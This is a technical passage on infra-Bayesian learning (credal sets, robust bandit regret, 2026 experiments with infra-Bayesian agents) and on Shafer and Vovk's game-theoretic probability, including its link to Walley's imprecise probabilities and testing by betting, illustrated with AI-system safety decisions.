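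A missing hypothesis isn't always so harmful. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner settles on 1/2, which is the best approximation among the biased-coin hypotheses. One could also add the doubling pattern to the learner's hypotheses. Gelb argues that such repairs are limited, because the real world contains the agent itself and often other agents of similar complexity, and no agent can perfectly model something more complex than itself.

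A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart with a single query about a fully connected network. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that no set of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn will contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the physical world, though a game or a simulation may be simple enough to model exactly.

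Another response to missing hypotheses is *agnostic learning*, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best of a given set of strategies. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that guarantees for agnostic learning are hard to obtain beyond prediction from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions, these guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data.

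### Hypotheses that leave something open

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described an environment that produces an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every second bit is 0, with no claim about the others. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution under which those bits are certain to be 0. The hypothesis can be true even if the other bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. Putting a prior over the members of the set would lose this advantage, because averaging them gives a single distribution that makes predictions about every bit.

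Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, turned the idea into a repeated game. In round $t$ the agent picks an action $x_t$. An adversary then picks any distribution from $h^*(x_t)$, the credal set that the true hypothesis $h^*$ assigns to that action, and an outcome $y_t$ drawn from this distribution determines the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. The most that an agent can guarantee per round under a hypothesis $h$ is

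$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} E_P[r(x,y)].$$

The agent's *regret* over $T$ rounds is its shortfall from what the true hypothesis guarantees:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

Suppose one action succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and a success is worth 1. The second action guarantees an expected 0.4 per round. Measured against that guarantee, an agent that averages 0.45 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 400 − 450 = −50, even if the first action would have averaged 0.7. The usual measure for adversarial environments compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, here the first, which gives a regret of 700 − 450 = 250. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prefer the more modest benchmark because regret against the stricter one can grow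 exponentially with the number of steps in some tasks.

The modest target is harder to meet than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the agent considers both "the second action succeeds at least 40% of the time" and "it succeeds at least 70% of the time", and both are true. To have low regret against the 70% hypothesis, the agent must earn an average reward of about 0.7. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses earns at least roughly what the most optimistic true one guarantees.

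In another of Gelb's examples, no single distribution would protect the agent. There are two unrelated yes–no questions, and each has a 1/2 probability of the answer being yes. A character called Omega, who can predict both the true answers and the agent's replies, chooses which question to ask. A correct reply gains 1.1, a wrong one loses 1, and the agent may decline. If the agent assumes that its reply has no effect on the truth, any single distribution gives yes or no a probability of at least 1/2, so replying seems to be worth at least 0.05. But the agent's two replies are both correct only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks a question that the agent will get wrong, and the average result is

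$$0.25 \times 1.1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475.$$

An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set allows any way of choosing the question declines. (If it could toss a coin that Omega can't predict, replying at random would be better still, at +0.05.)

### A class that an agent can learn efficiently

Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient learning algorithm for one class of hypotheses. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the action $x$ to the mean outcome $y$,

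$$Cy + Bx + d = 0,$$

and the adversary may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies them. The agent doesn't know $B$, $C$ or $d$. The theorem requires that every action has at least one possible mean outcome, and that the solutions of the equations stay clear of merely touching the edge of the outcome ball. Regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on the dimensions, the range of rewards and the distance from that edge case. If the agent runs for 100 times as long, the bound on its average shortfall per round drops to about a tenth.

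The method combines optimism about which hypothesis is true with pessimism within each hypothesis. In a simpler version, the algorithm starts with a small estimate of what the adversary can do and picks the action with the best worst case under that estimate. It repeats the action for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the estimate, the algorithm enlarges the estimate. This happens only about $\log n$ times and costs at most about $n$ each time. In the other blocks, the sampling error of the average is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each block costs about $\sqrt{n}$. The total is roughly

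$$n \log n + \frac{T}{n}\sqrt{n},$$

and choosing $n = T^{2/3}$ gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Ending a block as soon as the evidence against the estimate is strong enough improves this to $\sqrt{T}$. Kosoy and Pathak credit the improvement to an AI model, GPT-6 Astra.

Appel and Kosoy handle more general classes with an algorithm that simulates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose bets reliably make money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from the hypothesis's credal set. An extra bettor makes money if the forecasts overstate the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept profiting would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't keep making either mistake.

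In both papers, each round or multi-step episode starts afresh, so a mistake reduces reward but leaves later choices open. The guarantees therefore don't cover failures that end the trial or do permanent damage, which are often the ones that matter most in a safety decision.

### Keeping track of what did not happen

An agent that acts in several steps also has to update its credal sets. The generalised Bayes rule updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, which can make the agent abandon its own best plan. The 2020 introduction shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy environment, it earns a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent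 has no probabilities for which environment it is in.

| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, Bayes' rule favours neither environment, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both options guarantee only 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

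The plan was better because of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by replacing each distribution $\mu$ with a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which values a reward function $f$ at

$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b.$$

Before any observation, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of $\mu$ that fits it and adds the expected reward from the excluded branches to $b$. The remaining weight reflects how probable the observation was under $\mu$.

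After heads, both environments have a weight of 0.5. The constant is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Reverse Heads, because the agent would have said "tails" had the coin landed tails. The values are now

$$\text{"tails"}: \min\{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5,\; 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25\} = 0.5,$$

$$\text{"heads"}: \min\{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5,\; 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25\} = 0.25.$$

These are the same values as in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. (A final step rescales the numbers without changing their order.)

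The constants also resolve the earlier problem with dilation, in which a person would buy a ticket on the second toss for 0.4 but refuse it after seeing the first toss. Suppose the person plans to buy whatever the first toss shows, and it lands heads. If $q$ is the probability that the tosses match, buying is worth $0.5(q - 0.4)$ plus a constant of $0.5(0.6 - q)$ for the branch where the first toss lands tails. The total is 0.1 for every $q$. Refusing leaves only the constant, which could be as low as −0.2, so the person buys.

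To be consistent in this way, the agent can no longer keep its beliefs separate from its goals. To calculate the constant, it needs to know its reward function and what it would have done in the other branch, and an ordinary Bayesian update uses neither. An agent can get the same behaviour by choosing a complete plan at the start and never updating, but it then has to plan for every possible observation in advance.

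### The 2026 experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) reported the first working version of such an agent for simple repeated choices. With only one distribution in its set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. It was then given the two actions, whose success probabilities could change at every step within the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. It always chose the second action, and its worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents. This is a weak comparison, because each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

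They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent left the smaller prize whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy for the payoffs they used. They gave the agent the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

In the most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a safe world there is no further risk, but in a risky world the better arm sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for the arms but none for whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward at each step, and with Thompson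 sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Regret here is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
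| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's, because it kept choosing the worse arm.

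The prior had to be very wrong to cause this much damage. The regret figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. An agent that gives the risky world a probability of $\alpha$ then values the trapped arm at $0.7 - 10\alpha$ and the other at 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian who can tell the arms apart avoids the trap whenever $\alpha$ is above 4%. A prior of 10% on the risky world would probably have been enough to avoid it, even though the true share was 99%.

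The program stores only the corner points of each set, which keeps it manageable because an update never creates new ones. It handles tasks that have a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and in which one choice doesn't affect the next. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended it to multi-step tasks or neural networks. Its regret still grew in proportion to time.

### Is worst-case planning worth the cost?

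The mostly safe worlds illustrate the common objection that these agents are too cautious. The 2020 introduction replies that the worst case is only a lower bound, and that an agent will do better if the environment isn't hostile. In the trap experiment, however, the agent gave up most of the available reward although nothing was working against it. A better reply is that the agent can also give its hypotheses weights. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, an agent can average over hypotheses as a Bayesian does and take the worst case only within each one:

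$$\sum_h w_h \min_{P \in h} E_P[f].$$

In the developer's release decision, release is worth $10 - 1000p$. Suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of 95%, puts $p$ between 0.1% and 0.5%, and another, with a weight of 5%, puts it between 0.1% and 2%. The worst-case values of release are 5 under the first and −10 under the second. Their weighted average is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25, so the agent releases. If both ranges were combined into one set, the worst-case value would be −10 and the agent would not release. Weights can therefore keep one poorly supported scenario from determining the decision, but someone has to supply them, and sets were used partly to avoid that.

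Γ-maximin can also be less cautious than people expect, because it gives no extra protection against known risks. In an example from *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the rule, a person faces one of two boxes without knowing which and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays \$2 in one box and \$10 in the other. In either box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing \$1,000 and a 1% chance of a prize that brings its expected value to \$3 or \$5, depending on the box. The rule picks drawer A despite the almost certain loss, because its lowest expected value is \$3 and drawer B's is \$2.

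The results also depend on which sets the designer chooses. Appel and Kosoy argue that a partial description is often easier to get right than a full one. For a household robot, fixed probabilities may describe the movement of objects well enough, while a set covers the behaviour of people, who may react to the robot unpredictably. This helps, but the guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis to be true, and a true hypothesis can be too broad to be useful. For example, the set of all distributions is true of the coin with doubling runs, but it gives an agent no reason to bet on any flip. The designer therefore still needs some reliable knowledge of the environment.

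Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their efficient case make the problem NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis then has trouble finding the best action among infinitely many. An efficient algorithm exists when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as release, restrict and hold.

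For tasks with several steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. If an episode's guaranteed reward is at most 1, the bound is uninformative unless $T$ exceeds roughly $H^2S^3A$. With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, that is 500 million episodes. Their algorithm is also computationally inefficient. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory series of posts, suggests that imprecision could reduce these demands, because an agent can merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones, use sets of distributions to cover the lost detail, and still have a performance guarantee for the original task.

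## Probability as a betting game

In Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm, forecasts are good enough if no bettor can keep profiting from them. Shafer and Vovk base probability itself on this idea. They start from a game in which one player offers bets, another chooses which to accept, and a third decides the outcomes.

### The game, round by round

Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Probability and Finance as a Game*, call the three players Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. In the simplest version, each round concerns a yes-or-no event, such as whether a system fails that day.

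1. Forecaster announces a price $p_n$ between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens.
2. Skeptic chooses a number of tickets $s_n$. A negative number means selling tickets.
3. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

Skeptic starts with a capital of $K_0 = 1$, which changes by

$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

All the players see every move. Skeptic must never risk bankruptcy, so $K_n$ has to stay at or above 0 whatever Reality does. This limits each bet to

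$$-\frac{K_{n-1}}{1-p_n} \;\le\; s_n \;\le\; \frac{K_{n-1}}{p_n}.$$

With 1 unit of capital and a price of 0.2, for example, Skeptic can buy at most 5 tickets or sell at most 1.25.

The money is imaginary. Forecaster may be a person, a scientific theory or a computer program, and may use any information. Nobody has to specify what the price would have been if earlier rounds had gone differently, so the prices need not come from a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes.

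### The price of a payoff

Skeptic can combine bets from several rounds to produce payoffs that nobody offered directly. The *upper price* of a payoff $f$ is the least starting capital from which some strategy ends with at least $f$, whatever Reality does. If $G(\omega)$ is the strategy's total gain when the outcomes are $\omega$, then

$$\overline{E}(f) = \inf\{\alpha : \alpha + G(\omega) \ge f(\omega) \text{ for every } \omega, \text{ under some strategy}\}.$$

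In finance, covering an obligation like this is called hedging. The *lower price* is $\underline{E}(f) = -\overline{E}(-f)$, the largest amount that someone who owns $f$ can guarantee by betting.

Suppose a coin is tossed twice, and before each toss Forecaster buys and sells tickets on heads at 0.5. We can find the price of a payoff of 1 for two heads by working backwards from the second toss. If the first toss is heads, Skeptic needs 0.5 to buy a whole ticket on the second. If it is tails, Skeptic needs nothing. Skeptic can therefore start with 0.25 and buy half a ticket on the first toss, which leaves 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Someone who owns the payoff can sell the same tickets and end with 0.25 for certain, so the upper and lower prices are both 0.25.

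The hedge requires only the two offers at 0.5, whereas multiplying 1/2 by 1/2 to get the same number assumes that the tosses are independent.

### Ville's inequality

If the prices are right, Skeptic is unlikely ever to get rich. Ville's inequality says how unlikely. Suppose the prices come from a distribution $P$, and Skeptic starts with 1 unit and never risks bankruptcy. Then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

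$$P\big(K_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big) \le \alpha.$$

To prove it, let Skeptic stop betting as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Every bet has an expected gain of 0, so after any number of rounds $n$ the expected capital is still 1. The capital is at least $1/\alpha$ if Skeptic has reached the target and at least 0 if not, so

$$1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\text{target reached by round } n).$$

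The probability of reaching the target by round $n$ is therefore at most $\alpha$ for every $n$, and so is the probability of ever reaching it.

The argument also works without a distribution. If Skeptic starts with $\alpha$ instead of 1 and multiplies every bet by $\alpha$, stopping at the target leaves at least 1 unit, and every other sequence leaves at least 0. A capital of $\alpha$ is therefore enough to cover a payoff of 1 for reaching the target, so the upper price, or *upper probability*, of reaching it is at most $\alpha$.

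Ville also proved a converse. If an event has probability $\alpha$, Skeptic can bet so that the starting capital is multiplied by $1/\alpha$ whenever the event happens. An event therefore has a small probability exactly when Skeptic can multiply the capital by a large factor if it happens. In the coin game, 1 unit buys four copies of the hedge for two heads, which together pay 4 units if both tosses land heads.

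### A law of large numbers without a true distribution

The usual law of large numbers assumes that some distribution generates the outcomes. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, gives a version that needs only a betting strategy. Fix the number of rounds $N$ in advance, and let

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - p_i)$$

be Forecaster's total error so far. In round $n$, Skeptic buys $2S_{n-1}/N$ tickets. So if the events have happened more often than Forecaster's prices suggested, Skeptic bets that they will go on doing so. The capital after $n$ rounds works out as

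$$K_n = 1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big(S_n^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)^2\Big).$$

Each squared error is at most 1, so the subtracted sum never exceeds $N$ and Skeptic can't go bankrupt. For the same reason, the final capital is at least $S_N^2/N$. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ or more in either direction, Skeptic ends with at least $N\varepsilon^2$, so the upper probability of such an error is at most $1/(N\varepsilon^2)$.

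Suppose Forecaster's probabilities for 10,000 events average 30%, but 40% of the events happen. Skeptic then has at least 100 units. In general, Skeptic gets rich unless the frequency of events stays near the average forecast. This holds even if Forecaster follows hunches or changes methods halfway, and even if Reality chooses outcomes to make the forecasts wrong.

### When Forecaster offers only some bets

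Forecaster does not have to trade in both directions. Shafer and Vovk require only that Skeptic can add the offered bets together and scale them by any nonnegative number, and that the offers do not let Skeptic guarantee a profit. The first requirement makes the offers a convex cone, like Walley's set of desirable gambles.

Suppose Forecaster sells tickets on heads at 0.6 and buys them at 0.4. Most payoffs then have a lower price below their upper price. The last column of the table shows the range of probabilities if both tosses are independent and share an unknown chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

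| Payoff of 1 for | Lower and upper price in the game | Range with one fixed chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Exactly one head | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.5 |

To cover "exactly one head", Skeptic must bet on tails after a head and on heads after a tail. Either bet costs 0.6, so Skeptic needs 0.6 from the start. The game allows Reality to favour tails after heads and heads after tails, which a fixed chance rules out. So an assessor who says only that a probability is "between 40% and 60% each time" has not justified the narrow range in the last column. Justifying it requires the further claim that the chance stays the same, which may be false if, say, attackers respond to what happened last time.

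Some games have no probabilities. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, a share costs \$8 today and will be worth either \$5 or \$10 tomorrow. An investor who wants a payoff of \$100 if the share rises and nothing if it falls can start with \$60 and buy 20 shares, which will either gain \$40 or lose \$60. If the share might also stay at \$8, the payoff's upper price is still \$60, but its lower price falls to 0.

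A scientific theory can also give probabilities for some events but not others. In Vovk's example, the genetics of colour-blindness gives a boy a probability of 1/2 of being affected if his mother is a carrier, but does not give probabilities for which parents will have the next child. Skeptic can test the theory on the children without assuming a distribution for the parents.

### The correspondence with Walley's theory

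De Cooman and Hermans proved that these lower and upper prices equal Walley's under certain conditions. For the game, they assume that Reality's possible moves may depend on earlier outcomes but not on Skeptic's bets, and that the gain from a bet depends only on the current situation and Reality's next move. They also assume that bets can be added and scaled, that no bet guarantees a profit, and that the number of rounds has a fixed limit.

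On Walley's side, Forecaster says at the outset which gambles on Reality's next move are desirable in each situation that could arise. Each gamble is called off if its situation doesn't arise. Natural extension then combines these separate judgements into prices for payoffs that depend on the whole game. (If Reality can have infinitely many possible moves in a round, Forecaster must also accept certain infinite combinations of the called-off gambles.)

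The link between the two is that Skeptic takes the other side of Forecaster's gambles. If Forecaster accepts $h$, Skeptic can have $-h$. By natural extension, Forecaster is committed to buying $f$ at a price just below $\mu$ if

$$f - \mu \;\ge\; h_1 + h_2 + \dots$$

for some accepted gambles $h_1, h_2, \dots$ from the various situations. Skeptic's gain $G$ from the other side of these gambles is minus the sum on the right, so the condition is the same as $f + G \ge \mu$. That is the condition for somebody who owns $f$ to secure $\mu$ by betting as Skeptic. Walley's lower expectation of $f$ therefore equals Shafer and Vovk's lower price, both at the start and in every later situation before the end. In the coin example, 0.16 is both the most that Forecaster is committed to paying for the bet on two heads and the most that an owner of that bet can secure.

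Each theory gains something from this. Walley's gets the backward calculation used for the coin. For a system that moves between a few states, the work then grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas listing the combinations of extreme distributions takes exponentially more work. Walley's theory also gets a law of large numbers for one-sided prices. If Forecaster buys a gamble in each of $N$ rounds, and no gamble's best and worst payoffs differ by more than $B$, then Forecaster's upper probability of an average loss greater than $\varepsilon$ is at most

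$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{4B^2}\Big).$$

For tickets that pay 0 or 1, the probability of an average loss of 0.1 over 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 70 billion. The simple strategy from the previous proof gave a bound of only 1 in 100 for an error of that size.

Forecaster's beliefs at the start of the game could explain where the offers in Shafer and Vovk's theory come from. De Cooman and Hermans stress that Forecaster commits to these offers in advance. The theorem doesn't imply that Forecaster would name the same prices on reaching a situation, and De Cooman and Hermans see no obvious reason why the two sets of prices should be related.

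### Games without a last round

The upper price and the upper expectation can differ if the game can go on forever. Suppose that each day Forecaster is certain a system will not fail that day, and so gives away tickets that pay 1 if it does. Skeptic can take a free ticket each day and cover a payoff of 1 for "the system fails at some point" with no starting capital, so the upper price is 0. But natural extension under Walley's axioms combines only finitely many bets. The system could fail after the last day those bets cover, so the upper expectation is 1, and certainty about each day does not limit the probability that the system eventually fails.

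*A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) uses a process of this kind to argue that coherence alone is too weak for unlimited horizons. It proposes stronger axioms and shows that, when each round has finitely many possible outcomes, the most cautious prices satisfying them are those of one version of Shafer and Vovk's game. These prices also agree with ordinary probability theory if Forecaster has a single distribution for each round.

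A companion paper, *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020), traces the difference to a single round. With finitely many outcomes, a slightly weakened form of Shafer and Vovk's axioms amounts to Walley's coherence plus a continuity requirement, which matters for payoffs that can be infinite. So the correspondence holds in games that never end, but only for people who accept more than Walley's axioms. A safety decision about a fixed trial period doesn't require accepting more, because the game ends.

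### Commitments or predictions?

The theorem establishes that the numbers are equal, but not how to interpret them. Walley interprets a price as an expression of what a person is willing to do. The safety assessor in the running example accepts bets that put the probability of failure at 2% or less. If the system then fails, the assessor loses the bet, but the prices are still coherent. Vovk remarks that coherence by itself "does not establish any connections between forecasts and reality".

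Shafer and Vovk make that connection with a hypothesis that is not part of the mathematics. The hypothesis is that no strategy certain to avoid bankruptcy has a reasonable chance of multiplying its capital by a large factor. Under this hypothesis the failure does count against the assessor, because Skeptic could have spent 1 unit on fifty tickets at 0.02 each and ended with 50.

The hypothesis is a betting version of *Cournot's principle*, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Antoine Augustin Cournot argued in 1843 that only this principle gives probability theory any content about the world. According to Shafer (2007), in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*, many leading probabilists of the early twentieth century agreed, including Émile Borel and Andrei Kolmogorov. The event must be singled out in advance because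 every shuffle of a deck produces an order that was extremely improbable beforehand. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, points out that this condition is harder to overlook in the betting version, since nobody can place a bet after the event. The betting version also applies when Forecaster's prices don't define a full probability distribution.

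The principle is vaguer than the mathematics around it because somebody has to decide how large a factor is too large. Borel thought the answer depended on the scale of the problem. If enough people bet, one of them will get rich by luck. A tester trying ten strategies can allow for this by giving each a tenth of the capital. If one strategy multiplies its share by 1,000, the total capital still grows at least 100-fold. A single middling probability is nearly untestable, since a bet on an event with a 40% chance can return at most 2.5 times the stake.

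Is this a rival foundation, then? For games of limited length it can't be one mathematically, because the prices coincide.

Shafer and Vovk themselves count personal betting prices as one use of their framework. They call this use "games of belief" and do not adopt the hypothesis there. The disagreement is about what a price must be judged against.

Gillett, Shafer and Scherl (2003), in *Subjective Probability and Lower and Upper Prevision*, take a position in between. They ask whether people believe that they themselves could get very rich by betting at the stated prices, not whether they would be willing to pay those prices. This suits safety work because an assessor can sincerely put the probability of failure at 2% and still refuse to sell bets on failure at that price to an engineer who has just read the crash logs. The refusal is consistent with the 2% if the price is a judgement about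 what the assessor's own evidence could support rather than an offer to bet.

The two readings also treat disagreement differently. Two people can be coherent and disagree forever. If outcomes test their forecasts, however, they can't both keep doing well, a result that Vovk calls Jeffreys's law. Let Skeptic bet separately against two forecasters who announce distributions $P_i$ and $Q_i$ in round $i$. Skeptic has a strategy for which the two capitals $K_n$ and $L_n$ satisfy

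$$\sqrt{K_n L_n} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{H_i}, \qquad H_i = \sum_y \sqrt{P_i(y)\,Q_i(y)}.$$

Each $H_i$ is 1 if the forecasts agree and less than 1 if they don't. Suppose one forecaster always gives failure a probability of 1% and the other always gives it 3%. Then $H_i$ is about 0.9973, and after 1,685 rounds Skeptic has multiplied the money at least a hundredfold by betting against one of them, whatever the outcomes were. The formula doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

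### Forecasts designed to pass

If Skeptic's failure to get rich counts in Forecaster's favour, it matters how easily Forecaster can bring that failure about. In *defensive forecasting*, Forecaster chooses each price specifically to keep Skeptic from winning. Suppose Forecaster knows in advance how many tickets $S(p)$ Skeptic would buy at each price $p$, and that $S$ is continuous, so a small change in price means a small change in the bet. Shafer gives a short proof that Skeptic's capital then need never grow:

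- If $S(p) = 0$ at some price, Forecaster announces that price and Skeptic doesn't bet.
- If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster announces 1, and no ticket can pay more than it cost.
- If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic gets nothing for the tickets.

In each case Skeptic's gain, $S(p)(y-p)$, is zero or less for both outcomes. Forecaster needs no knowledge of the events.

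Passing one such test can be uninformative. If Skeptic always buys tickets, Forecaster can pass by announcing 100% every time, even though a Skeptic who sold tickets would win the first time an event didn't happen. A serious test therefore divides the capital among many strategies that test for different faults. Some check *calibration*, meaning that events given a probability of about 30% happen about 30% of the time. Others check whether this still holds among rounds with similar background information. Forecaster can defend against the whole combination. If a hundred strategies start with equal shares of the capital and the total never grows, none can multiply its share by more than 100.

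Forecaster may have no safe price if Skeptic's bets jump as the price changes. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price from 0.5 up, and Reality makes the event happen exactly when the price is below 0.5. Skeptic then wins at least 0.5 at every price. Forecaster can make the expected loss small by randomising. If Reality must choose before seeing whether the price is 0.49 or 0.51, each with probability 1/2, Skeptic's expected gain is only 0.01 for either outcome, and closer prices make it smaller still. However, *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) notes that against an adversary, no method can in general keep the total calibration error over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, which limits how fast forecasts can become calibrated.

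Shafer argues that because defensive forecasting works for any series of events, the idea of a chance mechanism behind the events adds nothing. It seems safer to conclude from good test results only that the forecasts agreed with the outcomes in the respects tested. Forecaster may have achieved this without understanding what produces the outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes, not foreseeing the future. Good results are also more impressive if Forecaster did not know the tests beforehand, because defensive forecasting depends on knowing $S$.

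Agreement with outcomes is still useful for repeated decisions. Suppose someone makes $N$ decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next outcome, and always picks the option with the lowest expected loss under the current forecast. Vovk shows that the upper probability of doing worse than another given strategy by an average of $\varepsilon$ or more per decision is at most $\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/8)$. With 10,000 decisions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is less than 4 in a million. The guarantee concerns averages, so it is of little use to a developer who is deciding on a single release and could lose 990 units.

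The kinds of mistakes in the record also matter. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) raises the question of why forecasts that have been calibrated so far should stay calibrated. A defensive forecaster can keep adjusting as errors come in, but rare failures produce hardly any errors. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 days without failing. Against a constant forecast of 1% a day, the best possible strategy would have multiplied Skeptic's capital by $1/0.99^{1000}$, or about 23,000. Against 0.1% the factor would have been only 2.7, and against 0.01% only 1.1. A record without failures can thus discredit a forecast that was much too pessimistic, but not one that was too optimistic. Skeptic can gain nothing against a forecast of exactly zero until the first failure.

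## Testing a safety claim by betting against it

Suppose a developer claims that a system fails on at most 1% of tasks. An assessor who doubts this can play Skeptic and bet against the claim. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposed reporting statistical test results this way because he thinks p-values are too complicated to explain to a wide audience.

### The betting score

Start with the simpler claim that the failure rate is exactly 1%, which fixes a single distribution $P$ over the test results. Before seeing a result $y$, Skeptic chooses a payoff $S$ that is never negative and buys it for its expected value under $P$. The *betting score* is the factor by which the bet multiplies the money risked:

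$$\frac{S(y)}{E_P(S)}.$$

Only the ratio matters, so we can set the price to 1. Statisticians also call the score an *e-value* and the claim under test the *null hypothesis*.

A conventional test at the 5% level is a bet of this kind. The tester chooses in advance a set of results with probability 5% under $P$. The bet returns 20 times the stake if the result falls in the set and nothing otherwise. Shafer also allows bets that return amounts in between, so the score can measure how strong the evidence is.

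Every betting score is a likelihood ratio, meaning that it compares how probable the result is under two distributions. Because $S$ has a price of 1,

$$\sum_y S(y)\,P(y) = 1,$$

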